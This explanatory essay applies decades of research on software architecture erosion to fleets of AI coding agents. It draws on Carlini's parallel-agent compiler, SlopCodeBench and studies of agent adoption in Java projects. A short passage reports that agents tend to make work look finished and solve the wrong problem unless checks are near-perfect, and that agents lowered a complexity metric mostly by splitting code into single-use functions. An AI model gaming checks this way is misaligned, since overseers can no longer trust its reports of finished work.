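# What software architecture erosion research predicts for fleets of AI coding agents

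## Shared codebases and stateless coding agents

Most large programs are written by many people over many years and tend to become harder to change as they age. Researchers have studied this decay for decades through work on architectural erosion (a program's structure drifts away from its design), technical debt (past shortcuts make later changes harder), code ownership (whether somebody looks after a given part) and Conway's law (a system's structure copies the communication structure of the organisation that designed it). Nearly all of their evidence comes from human teams. Since 2025, though, a growing share of code has come from coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit them and run commands to finish a programming task by themselves. A fleet is many agents working on one codebase, at the same time or one after another. Fleets are too new to have a research literature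 of comparable depth, so the older findings are the obvious source of predictions. Applying them is difficult because an agent resembles a programmer in some ways and differs sharply in others.

### A small online shop

A small online shop might run on a program with three modules, which are parts that each have their own job. The orders module tracks purchases, the billing module charges and refunds customers, and the users module stores names, addresses and passwords. Orders calls code in billing to charge a card, so it has a dependency on billing. Orders also depends on users for the delivery address, and billing depends on users for the name on the invoice. Users depends on neither, and the designers want to keep it that way. The program's architecture is its division into modules, together with the rules on which module may depend on which.

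Coupling is the degree to which a change in one module forces changes in another. If a shop's orders module uses the billing module only through one function, which charges a customer a given amount, a programmer can rewrite everything behind that function and orders will keep working. If orders reads billing's database tables directly, renaming a single column can stop the shop from taking orders.

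The shop's files and their full history sit in a repository, which most teams manage with a program called Git and many host on GitHub. A developer who wants to add discount codes starts a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version alone, and saves work there as commits, which are sets of changes recorded with an author, a date and a message. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the branch into the main version. Colleagues read and comment on the changes in a code review, and once they approve, someone merges the branch, and Git combines its changes with whatever other people have added to the main version in the meantime. If both sides have edited the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict that someone has to resolve by hand.

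A test is a small program that runs part of the shop and checks the result, for example that a refund equals the price on the order. Suppose the discount code lowers the price in orders, but billing still refunds the list price. Some refunds are now wrong. This is a regression, a change that breaks something that worked before. The old refund test still passes because it buys one item at full price. Only a test that combines a discount with a refund would catch the fault before the merge.

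### How a coding agent works

A coding agent combines a language model, which takes in text and produces text, with a harness, the software that opens files and runs commands for the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in the billing module. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies without requesting a tool. To fix the shop's refunds, an agent would typically run the tests, read the error message, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. Anthropic's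 guide to its own coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, gives a similar example.

Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the information in its prompt. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that it can handle in one call. If a long task fills the window, the harness compacts the session by replacing the history with a shorter summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. As of January 2026, each Codex request included the full conversation history because OpenAI's servers did not store it.

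Coding agents are stateless in the sense that they keep no memory of earlier tasks. The context is lost when a session ends, and the work does not change the model's parameters, so each new session has only its instructions and what it reads.

Only written information carries over from one agent session to the next. Many repositories contain an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which agents read before they work. Claude Code can save notes, and it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first, at the start of each session. Agents can also read the repository's code, comments, tests and commit history.

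An agent might learn from a shop's owner on Monday that billing rounds the tax on each item, not on the total, because the accountant asked for it. If the agent finishes its task without writing this down, another session may "correct" the rounding on Tuesday. A human programmer might have remembered the reason or asked the code's author. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) argues that review and audit assume an author who stays available, while an agent's session ends "leaving no colleague to ask". Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software company, and propose a signed log of agent sessions as the remedy, but the observation holds whether or not one wants the log.

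### Fleets in practice

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which a fleet of 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

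Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with a private copy of the shared repository. It claimed a task by adding a small text file to the repository, did the work, merged in the others' finished work, uploaded the result and deleted the claim. The harness then restarted the cycle with a new session in "a fresh container with no context". No agent directed the others, and they could exchange information only through the repository.

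Carlini reports problems familiar from large human projects. Merge conflicts were frequent. Agents often reimplemented existing features, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code. Towards the end, new features regularly broke old ones until stricter automated testing curbed the regressions. This is one person's account of one project, with no human team for comparison, and Anthropic has since replaced the model used, Claude Opus 4.6. But it does describe in detail how a fleet works day to day.

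Commercial tools now offer something similar to ordinary developers. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, describes a GitHub app that runs agents on several repositories in parallel sessions. Most fleets are probably less deliberate than Carlini's. Five developers at the shop who each start a few agents a day also have a fleet, even if nobody planned one.

EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports, from GitHub's figures, that about 110 million pull requests, more than 40 percent of the site's total, began as an agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. Those totals generally include private repositories. Studies that cover only public code, and count other things, give lower numbers from earlier in the year. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 22 to 29 percent of some 128,000 GitHub projects in February. *Detecting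 AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that the share of commits attributable to AI in the projects it followed rose from 1.6 percent in December 2025 to 6.7 percent in March 2026, excluding commits by conventional bots. All of these measures rise steeply, but their levels differ because a project with a single agent commit counts fully in one and hardly at all in another.

### How an agent differs from a person

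Memory is the difference between human developers and coding agents that bears most directly on architectural decay. In the position paper *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) contrast people, who can hold only a few items in mind at once but remember a project for years, with models, which can take in an enormous amount at once but retain none of it. Human teams keep much of what they rely on, such as the reason for an ugly shortcut, only in their heads, and an agent has no equivalent place to keep it.

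Wang and colleagues conclude from this that hiding the inside of each module hinders agents by keeping code out of their view. They argue that programmers divide code this way chiefly because human working memory is small. They report no experiment, and they concede that modules also limit unintended interactions and let parts of a system change independently, benefits that don't depend on memory size. An agent that edits billing can break orders as easily as a person can, so at least part of the case for modules also applies to agents.

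An agent can read all of the small shop's code much faster than a new employee could, but larger programs can exceed its context window. Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents* that even a million-token window fills up, and that the quality of a model's work declines well before it is full. At roughly ten tokens per line, Carlini's compiler alone would fill such a window. An agent in a large codebase therefore works from a selection of files, and its changes don't take the rest into account.

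People lose time and concentration when they stop to talk, and they often skip it. An agent can write a page of explanation in seconds, but every page takes up space in the recipient's context window. Some of the content also gets lost. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent handing over its work has to compress everything in its context into a few paragraphs of English, from which the next agent must reconstruct that context. Human colleagues have the same problem, though they can usually draw on years of shared experience.

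People on a human team have different training and blind spots, while a fleet often consists of many copies of one model or a few closely related ones. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 83 percent of the visible agent output on public GitHub to Claude Code. That figure is probably too high, because Claude Code signs its commits by default and the tracker counts different units for different products, but the output is still concentrated. Copies of one model are likely to share habits and make the same mistakes, so a copy that reviews another copy's pull request may miss the same problems its author missed.

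Agents can produce code changes much faster than people can, but the people who review those changes read no faster than before. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) describe a developer who submitted 176 pull requests in three years, then 164 in three days with the help of agents. In the same study, which covers the first half of 2025, projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. If a codebase decays with each change, and not just with age, a fleet could cause years of decay in weeks.

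The difference in motives between programmers and agents is the hardest to weigh. Programmers cut corners to meet deadlines, avoid touching a colleague's code and take pride in parts they regard as their own. An agent has no career and no colleagues to offend, but training gives it a strong tendency to bring its task to a state that looks finished. Carlini found that the automatic checks had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. So agents may take similar shortcuts for reasons other than deadlines.

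These differences also change over time. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an older model that ended tasks too early as its context window filled. Anthropic's engineers changed their harness to compensate, and they warn that assumptions about a model's limits become outdated as models improve.

### When a finding carries over

A finding about human teams carries over to fleets of coding agents if its cause is also present in fleets and the predicted effect appears in data on them.

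Suppose a study found that human developers kept breaking the shop's rule that the users module may not depend on any other module. If they broke it because nobody had told them about it, the same cause is present in a fleet of agents, where every session starts without knowledge of the rule. If they knew the rule but broke it under deadline pressure, that cause may well be absent. In both cases, any claim about whether agents break the rule is a prediction until someone counts the violations in their changes. If agents break it often even though the human cause is absent, the violations have some other cause, and the remedy that helped the human team may not help the fleet.

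The data on agents come in three kinds. The most plentiful are correlations from repositories. Researchers collect thousands of commits or pull requests and look for patterns, such as whether agents' changes contain more duplicated code than people's. They first have to identify which changes came from agents. Li and colleagues relied on visible signs such as a bot's account name, a branch name that starts with "codex/" or a line that names Claude as co-author. Developers can switch off the co-author line, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) cautions that simple counts of these signs are imprecise and may include false positives.

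It is also hard to infer causes from mined data. According to GitHub, new repositories with a configuration file for agents had eight times as many commits as those without one. The file may not have caused the difference, since busy projects are more likely to add one, and EconoTimes rightly does not conclude that it did. Some events are also missing from the data. Sarkar (2026) points out in *Before the Pull Request* that when two agents do the same task and one abandons its copy, the history contains only the other copy.

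A difference-in-differences comparison gives better evidence of causation. Researchers follow projects that adopt agents and similar projects that don't, before and after the date of adoption. If forbidden dependencies rise from 10 to 16 in the adopting projects and from 10 to 12 in the others, the estimated effect of the agents is the difference between the two increases, 6 minus 2, or 4 forbidden dependencies. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. The method assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without agents. This assumption fails if, for example, teams tend to adopt agents just when they start a rush of new features.

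In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed. In the paired version, an agent does the same task twice from the same starting point, for example with and without an instruction file, so that differences in task difficulty don't affect the comparison. Researchers need many pairs because a model's output varies from run to run.

Sarkar had groups of up to 32 agents work on one pool of tasks and varied only how they coordinated. Without coordination, 78 percent of the completed work in the largest group repeated something a teammate had already done. With locks on tasks and a shared record of finished work, none did. But the agents were simple scripted programs, which Sarkar chose over language models to keep the comparison controlled, and the tasks were abstract units containing no code. The direction of the result is therefore easier to trust than its size.

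Experiments with real models are limited by time, since human codebases decay over years and few researchers can run a fleet for more than a few weeks. Agents' speed partly makes up for this, because erosion presumably depends more on the number of changes than on elapsed time. Carlini's fleet ran nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks.

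## Architectural erosion in systems written by people

Suppose a programmer at the small shop wants the account page to show a customer's last three purchases. The quickest way is to let the users module call orders. The page works and every test passes, but the users module now depends on another module, which the designers had ruled out. One such call does little harm, but after dozens of them, a change to orders can break the login page, and nobody can work on one module without reading the others. Architectural erosion is the growth of the gap between the architecture a team intends and the one its code has.

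Perry and Wolf (1992) introduced the term *architectural erosion* in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*. They attributed erosion to violations of the architecture, which they compared to removing load-bearing walls. They distinguished it from architectural drift, in which programmers are merely insensitive to the architecture. Drift makes a program incoherent and hard to adapt, and it makes later violations more likely because people can no longer see the structure they should respect.

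*Understanding software architecture erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reviews 73 papers. Most of those that define erosion describe it as Perry and Wolf did, while others stress declining quality or growing resistance to change. The review adds two refinements that matter for measuring erosion. First, the intended architecture is the one the team wants now, which may differ from the original plan. If the shop's designers decide that the users code may call the orders code after all, the gap closes without any change to the code. Second, breaking a rule for only a release or two does not count as erosion.

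### Ageing, complexity and messy functions

*Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) describes two ways in which programs age. The first, "lack of movement", happens when users come to expect more and nobody updates the program. Parnas's first product, from 1960, would still have done its job perfectly in 1994, but nobody would have wanted it. The second, "ignorant surgery", happens when people change a program without understanding the idea behind its design. Maintainers then have to know both the original design rules and the exceptions that the changes introduced. After enough such changes, the original designers no longer understand the program, and the people who made the changes never did. Only ignorant surgery erodes the architecture, because a program that nobody changes keeps its structure even if it becomes obsolete.

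Lehman, who studied large programs at IBM from the 1970s, formulated laws of software evolution. According to the position paper *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), one of them is that systems become more complex unless somebody works to maintain their structure. Complexity can grow without erosion. If the shop adds gift cards, subscriptions and foreign currencies as three well-separated modules, its program becomes more complex but still follows its design. However, a larger program gives people more opportunities to break a rule they have not noticed.

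Messy code inside one function is also distinct from architectural erosion. A 600-line refund function full of nested conditions is unpleasant to edit, but it doesn't harm the architecture if the rest of the shop calls it in the agreed way. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) cites a study by Esposito and colleagues in which 33.8 percent of the warnings from automatic code-inspection tools never occurred together with an architectural smell. A rise in code-level warnings is therefore weak evidence of erosion.

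### Measuring erosion without a plan

Erosion is a gap between a system's intended architecture and its code. The code can be read, but the intended architecture often exists only in people's heads. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a study of 395 developers whose architecture documents were mostly incomplete, informal and out of date. Even with a good document, somebody has to work out which files belong to which module, and nine papers in the mapping study by Li, Liang and colleagues identify this as an obstacle.

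Written rules can also mislead researchers about erosion. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 dependency rules that developers had written into instruction files. The code already broke 33 of them on the day they were written, usually because of older code. A researcher who compared the rules with the code only once, a few years later, might mistake these violations for erosion, although the code had never followed the rules.

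Researchers therefore often count architectural smells, harmful patterns of dependency between modules, which tools can detect from the code alone. One widely used tool, Arcan, reads the source files, builds a graph of which components depend on which, and searches it for known smells. In *On the evolution and impact of Architectural Smells*, Sas, Avgeriou and Uyumaz (2022) used Arcan to track four smells.

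A cyclic dependency is a loop in which a component depends on itself through other components. Two sensible changes can create one. Suppose the shop has a new discounts module, which does not yet depend on anything. One developer fixes the faulty refunds by having billing call discounts to find out how much the customer actually paid. In the same week, another developer builds a loyalty offer, for which discounts calls billing to check whether the customer has settled earlier invoices. Each change is short and correct, and a reviewer who looked at only one would see nothing wrong, but together they create a loop. From then on, nobody can test or release either module without the other, and a change to one may require a change to the other.

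An unstable dependency occurs when a component relies on others that are more likely to change than it is. Instability is usually measured as outgoing dependencies divided by all dependencies, incoming and outgoing. In the original shop, users has two incoming dependencies and none outgoing, so its instability is 0. Orders has two outgoing and none incoming, so its instability is 1. Once the account page calls orders, users rises to 1/3 and orders falls to 2/3, and users now depends on a component less stable than itself. Arcan reports this smell when at least 30 percent of a component's dependencies are on less stable components. The call also creates a dependency cycle, since orders already depends on users.

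A hub-like dependency is a component with too many incoming and outgoing dependencies. Arcan flags a component if both counts exceed the system's median and differ by less than a quarter of their total. In a system where most modules have two or three of each, a module with eight incoming and six outgoing dependencies would qualify, but one with twelve incoming and two outgoing would not, because its dependencies are mostly incoming.

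A god component is much larger than the others in the same system. According to Sas and colleagues, such components usually grow through many small additions, each too minor to prompt anyone to split the component up.

Smells are an imperfect substitute for the intended architecture. If orders starts reading billing's database tables directly instead of calling the agreed function, the pattern in the graph does not change, because there was already an arrow from orders to billing. A loop that counts as a smell may also be one the team accepted on purpose. Arcan makes mistakes too. In earlier validation studies, between 70 and 100 percent of the smells it reported were real. Smell counts are most useful for comparing a system with its own past, since many of these errors stay the same from one version to the next.

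### Decay in a telephone switch

*Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001), the best-known long-term study, draws on change records rather than smells. The researchers had the complete change records of the software for a telephone switching system. The software was then about fifteen years old, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it. They counted code as decayed if it was harder to change than it should be, in cost, time or quality. They analyzed one subsystem with about 100 modules and 2,500 files, to which developers had made some 27,000 recorded modifications.

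Eick and colleagues first looked at how far each modification spread. In well-divided code, most changes stay in one place. The probability that a modification touched more than one file fell during early development to a low of less than 2 percent in 1989, then rose to more than 5 percent by 1996.

They also examined whether the boundaries between modules were weakening. They mapped the modules, placing two close together if developers often changed both in the same modification. In 1988 the map showed two separate clusters, of 11 and 26 modules. The distance between the clusters, relative to their spread, fell from 6.43 that year to 3.77 in 1989 and 3.56 in 1996, when no division was visible. The researchers suspect that new features were partly responsible. For example, the original designers of such systems had assumed that a subscriber's telephone stays in one place, and mobile phones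 broke that assumption.

They also tried to predict which modules would have faults over the next two years. In their best model, each past change to a module adds to its expected faults in proportion to

e^(−0.75 × age of the change in years) × log(lines added + lines deleted).

A change made three years ago therefore counts about a tenth as much as an identical one made today. Once the model included the size and date of past changes, adding the module's size, its complexity or the number of developers who had worked on it did not improve the predictions. Eick and colleagues conclude that change itself causes faults. Their data also fit a milder explanation, that modules under active development have more faults because people are building new things there.

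They found that new features that touched more files took more effort, but they had effort records for only 54 features and call this result suggestive.

They found no dramatic, widespread decay, and they acknowledge that part of the wider spread of changes may reflect the subsystem's growth. The switch was a successful product, and developers could still add features to it. The study also covered only this one system. During the system's lifetime, one of the organisations working on it began assigning developers features instead of modules, which may have affected the results.

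### How smells develop over time

The smell studies cover shorter periods but more systems. Sas and colleagues followed nine C and C++ projects at ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-production machines, through more than 30 releases each over two years. The last release had more than 20 million lines of code. Existing smells tended to grow and involve more components. How long they lasted depended heavily on their type, and some components had several smells. The researchers also interviewed 12 of the developers and architects, who associated smells with components that change often, changes that spread, and severe bugs.

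In a similar study, Gnoyke, Schulze and Krüger traced three types of smell through 485 versions of 14 open-source systems. Larsen and Moghaddam read the two studies as evidence that smells persist, compound and resist removal, and that erosion is the normal course of development. The pattern holds in both one company's machine-control software and unrelated open-source projects, so it is unlikely to be specific to one team.

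*Architectural Decay as Predictor of Issue- and Change-Proneness* (Le et al., 2021) found that, in ten open-source systems, models built on current smells accurately predicted which parts would later have more reported problems and more changes. Bochicchio et al. (2025) found that developers have to change files together more often when those files have smells, and that the difference becomes clearer as the amount of code increases. These findings are correlations. The central parts of a program attract both dependencies and work, so removing the smells would probably leave some of the trouble.

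### Causes and remedies

The reasons people let a structure erode are less well established than the fact that they do. In the mapping study by Li, Liang and colleagues, 47 of the 73 papers give causes, sorted into 13 groups. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021) draws on practitioners' views and lists 15. These lists record how often authors mention a cause, but nobody has measured how much each one contributes. The most frequent cause, with 18 papers, is "architecture violation", which is close to the definition of erosion and explains little. For predictions about agents, it is more useful to ask which causes depend on human limits.

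Ten of the papers list deadline pressure as a cause of erosion. Eick and colleagues also list time pressure, along with low morale and differences in skill between programmers. Forgetting and staff turnover are causes too, since a programmer who knew why users must stay independent may forget the reason or leave the company. Eleven papers mention this kind of lost knowledge, though most of them point to missing documentation and only two to turnover.

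Other causes would be present whoever wrote the code. New requirements may not fit the original design, as with mobile phones in the telephone switch, or the design may have been poor from the start. Programs also grow. The most important cause is that a person who fixes one part of a large program sees little of the rest. The developers who created the loop between billing and discounts did so because neither knew what the other was doing, not because they were careless or in a hurry. Parnas's ignorant surgery is similar, because the damage comes from not knowing the design, whatever the reason.

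This last cause fits coding agents closely. *Beyond the 'Diff'* gives an invented but plausible example in which a user asks an agent to speed up a product catalogue in a program whose architecture requires every database request to go through one module. The agent adds a cache, a store of recent results, and fills it by querying the database directly from another module. The catalogue is faster and the tests pass, but the agent has violated the architecture, as a human newcomer might well have done.

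It is harder to say whether lost knowledge causes erosion in agent fleets. Agents don't resign or gradually forget over years, but they are stateless, so each new session also starts without what earlier sessions learned. Deadline pressure is the cause that fleets most likely lack.

The causes also affect which remedies are likely to work. More time would help programmers who cut corners under pressure, but it would not have helped the two developers at the shop. Written design decisions help people who do not know the design, if they read them. Conformance checking, the automatic comparison of code with stated rules, catches a violation whatever its cause. It is mentioned in 20 of the 73 papers in the mapping study, more than any other remedy. Other papers propose regular monitoring, repairing the damaged parts or reorganising the code. Parnas recommended designing for likely changes, keeping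 precise documentation and having others review designs, but he expected these steps only to slow ageing, because nobody can predict every change.

Teams do not always repair the violations they find. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later, and architects often changed the model of the architecture instead of the code. Eick and colleagues found only tentative evidence that maintenance done purely to improve the code slows its decay.

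### The prediction for fleets

Two findings about human teams are most relevant to fleets. Erosion comes from changes to the code rather than the passage of time, and at least one major cause, local changes made without a view of the whole system, does not depend on human weakness. These findings lead to the prediction that forbidden dependencies and architectural smells will accumulate with the number of changes in a codebase where agents make most of them and nobody sets aside effort for its structure. The rate per change will be at least as high as in comparable projects maintained by people.

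The second part is less certain than the first. Freedom from deadlines would slow erosion in fleets, but losing unwritten knowledge would speed it up, and the studies of human developers don't show which effect is larger.

A fair test has to count new violations and smells per merged change. Smells per line of code can fall merely because the code grows, as Larsen and Moghaddam found in projects that adopted agents. The test also has to run for more than a month, because a flat count by then would be weak evidence either way. The subsystem that Eick and colleagues studied had received about 27,000 modifications. At the pace of Carlini's compiler project, roughly 1,000 sessions a week, a fleet would need about half a year to match that, if one session corresponds to one modification.

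The first part of the prediction is wrong if the counts stay level over thousands of agents' changes, even without checks or clean-up. In that case, a limited view of the code does not erode an architecture when agents do the work. The second part is wrong if the counts rise, but more slowly per change than in similar human projects. Deadlines and other human pressures would then more likely explain much of the erosion in the older studies.

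## Whether agent-written code erodes faster

Two studies from 2026 give seemingly conflicting evidence on whether agents erode a program's structure faster than people do. In one, agents repeatedly extended programs they had written themselves, and the structure got worse in 77 percent of runs, and faster than in human projects. In the other, established Java projects adopted agents, and the number of architectural smells hardly changed. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things in different kinds of project.

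### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints, three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, an agent writes a program starting from an empty folder. At each later one, it has to extend its own code to meet new requirements. Every checkpoint starts a new session that keeps only the files, so the agent can't see its earlier reasoning. Agents in a fleet have the same limitation, but in this benchmark only one agent works at a time. The requirements describe the program's external behavior, and the agent chooses the internal structure. It never sees the tests.

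In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool that at first has to handle only Python files, then also JavaScript and C++, and by the fifth checkpoint Go, Rust and Java as well. An agent that scattered assumptions about Python through its code has to rewrite much of it, while one that kept each language's code separate only has to add to it.

Orlanski and colleagues call their main measure structural erosion, but it looks inside functions and ignores the dependencies between modules. It is closer to a measure of messy functions than of architectural erosion, so "erosion score" is a safer name. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each "if" adds 1. The score gives each function a mass and then asks how much of the total lies in complicated functions:

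mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion score = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose the small shop's program had only three functions.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a customer | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| Send a receipt | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Look up an address | 4 | 9 | 4 × 3 = 12 |

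Only the refund function has a complexity above 10, so the erosion score is 72 ÷ 100, or 0.72. If an agent adds the discount rules to that function, raising its complexity to 16 and its length to 49 lines, its mass becomes 112 and the score rises to 112 ÷ 140, or 0.80. If the agent instead split the enlarged function into three, each with a complexity of 6 and 16 lines, the three would together have the same 15 branches, but none would have a complexity above 10, so the score would be 0.

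Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. The score rose in 77 percent of runs, and the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7 between the first checkpoint and the last. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function that grew to 240 lines by the eighth checkpoint, while the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent handled each of seven command-line options with its own copy of the same two branches instead of moving the shared logic into a separate function.

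For comparison, the researchers sampled up to 30 commits from each of 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' programs had an average erosion score of 0.68, twice the human projects' 0.34. The agents' score rose by about 0.026 per checkpoint, while the typical human project's rose by about 0.005 from one sampled commit to the next. The score rose in 53 percent of the human projects.

The difference in level is easier to interpret than the difference in speed. The fivefold gap in speed does not mean that an agent's change does five times the damage of a person's. A checkpoint adds whole features to a small program, whereas a commit may change a single line, and years of work may separate two sampled commits. The human projects had also lasted long enough to attract users, and some that decayed quickly were presumably abandoned before anyone could sample them.

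### Better prompts, feedback and newer models

Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether better instructions help. One prompt told agents to avoid oversized functions, deep nesting and needless code, and another told them to plan before writing. With the first prompt, the average erosion score fell by 34 to 57 percent, from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT 5.3 Codex, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT 5.4 and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT 5.5. The paper's summary gives inconsistent figures, "up to a third" in one place and 62.3 percent in another, so the raw scores are more reliable.

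With this prompt, two of the three models scored lower than the average human project. The code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint in most cases, and only GPT 5.4 finished with better code than it started with. The researchers conclude that prompts lower the starting score without slowing the decline in code quality. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12 percent on average and slightly reduced the share of checkpoints the agents solved.

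Newer models still have the problem. In November 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, listed a score of 0.467 for Claude Fable 5.1, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.495 at a very high effort setting, which lets the model reason for longer, and 0.700 at medium effort. GPT 6 Astra scored 0.559 and 0.701 at the same two settings. All of these scores are above the human average, and only Fable 5.1 scored lower than GPT 5.5, an older model that scored 0.494.

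The same leaderboard does show progress on verbosity, the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated. GPT 6 Astra scores 0.158 at very high effort, lower than the human projects' 0.19. Newer models seem to have learned to avoid superfluous code sooner than they learned to spread complexity across functions. The leaderboard gives only averages, so we can't tell from it whether their code also declines more slowly.

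Continuous measurement worked much better than a prompt. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) checked the code after every agent step that changed it, listed the functions with a complexity above 6 and asked the agent to simplify them. They tested four smaller models from the second half of 2026 on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. With this feedback, the average score stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. The same models ended between 0.046 and 0.696 when they got a general reminder but no measurements. The researchers detected no effect on whether the programs worked, but they could not rule out a small loss.

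So the score doesn't have to rise when agents extend their own code. It is also easy to lower without improving the code much. When Chapados and colleagues put functions that were used only once back into the code that called them, only 8 to 18 percent of the gain on SlopCodeBench remained for three of the four models. The agents had mostly moved code into single-use functions, as the imaginary agent did with the shop's refund function. They did simplify the code somewhat, since the total number of branches fell by 14 to 21 percent for those models.

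*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) finds that complexity and verbosity do not fully explain the differences in maintainability between agents' and people's code, and that the causes are often subtler.

### Smells in established Java projects

Larsen and Moghaddam instead studied the dependencies between parts of a program. They matched 74 open-source Java projects that had an agent configuration file or commits naming an agent as co-author with 77 similar projects that had neither. They ran Arcan on 1,811 monthly snapshots, taken from six months before adoption to six months after it, and compared the two groups by difference-in-differences.

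Adoption raised the number of smells by an estimated 1.1 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. The amount of code grew by 12.8 percent. Smell density, the number of smells per thousand lines, fell by 6.7 percent.

Smell density can fall even when nobody removes a smell. Suppose a project has 200 smells in 100,000 lines, or 2 per thousand lines. After it adopts agents, the smells increase by 1 percent to 202 and the code by 13 percent to 113,000 lines. Density is now 202 ÷ 113, or about 1.79 per thousand lines, which is 10.6 percent lower. It fell because the 13,000 new lines came with only 2 additional smells, when at the old density they would have come with 26.

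This calculation gives a larger fall than the published 6.7 percent, for two reasons. Larsen and Moghaddam estimated the effects on smells, lines and density separately, each as an average over projects of very different sizes, so the three percentages need not be exactly consistent. They also added 1 to each density before taking its logarithm, which keeps snapshots with no smells in the data but shrinks changes in small densities. In the example, (1.79 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1) is 0.93, a fall of 7 percent. When they dropped the snapshots with no smells and used the plain logarithm, they estimated a fall of 13 percent.

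Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading the lower smell density as an improvement, and conclude that agents added code without adding smells in proportion. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the number of smells runs from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 11 percent. The smells may have grown almost as fast as the code.

The total also combines types of smell that differ greatly in number. An average snapshot contained 333 cyclic dependencies and fewer than 10 of any other type, and more than half of the cycles were between individual classes, which are much smaller than modules. Unstable dependencies increased by 5.8 percent, but this could be chance, since the researchers tested four types of smell. They also lost 29 of the 180 matched projects, mostly because Arcan failed on them. The failures were concentrated among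 the largest projects, where one would most expect agents to lose track of the overall architecture.

### Warnings and complexity after adoption

The Java result is surprising partly because an earlier and larger study had found clear damage. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The study dated adoption from the first commit of a Cursor configuration file, usually between August 2024 and March 2025. It used SonarQube, which flags likely faults and bad practices and rates how hard code is to follow.

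After adoption, warnings rose by 30 percent and complexity by 41 percent, and both stayed high. Developers added an average of 28.6 percent more lines per month, but most of this gain came in the first two months.

Warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase, so they rise as a project grows, even if the new code is as good as the old. He and colleagues fitted a second model that controls for each project's size and recent development. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was about 9 percent higher than in comparable projects. Most of the extra warnings came from having more code, while some of the extra complexity seems to come from the way agents write.

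Larsen and Moghaddam instead compare the 30 percent rise in warnings with the 28.6 percent rise in lines and infer that quality per line declined. The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the 28.6 percent is the rise in lines added each month, not in the size of the codebase. Once codebase size is taken into account, the two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. Both describe projects that grew faster after adopting agents, with some extra complexity inside functions and no clear increase in harmful dependencies.

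### Inside functions and between modules

The simplest way to reconcile the results is that agents write complicated functions but mostly respect the boundaries between modules. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest this but call it untested. It fits the measures because the erosion score and SonarQube's complexity metric measure the code inside functions, while Arcan analyzes dependencies between parts of the code.

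It is also plausible given how agents work. An agent asked to make refunds handle discounts can read one file, add a branch to the refund function, and pass the tests. The function gets longer, but no new dependency appears. When the agent does need code from another module, the existing files contain dozens of examples of which module normally calls which, and language models are good at continuing patterns.

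To confirm this, researchers would have to apply both kinds of measure to the same projects, because Orlanski and colleagues did not count dependencies and Larsen and Moghaddam did not measure complexity. Even then, Arcan would miss some violations, such as orders reading billing's database tables directly.

### New projects and established ones

The studies also differ in their starting points. The SlopCodeBench agents began with an empty folder. The Java projects were on average more than six years old and had about 45,000 lines, so people had settled their structure long before agents started working on them. The Cursor projects were younger, with a median age of about 17 months when the researchers collected their data.

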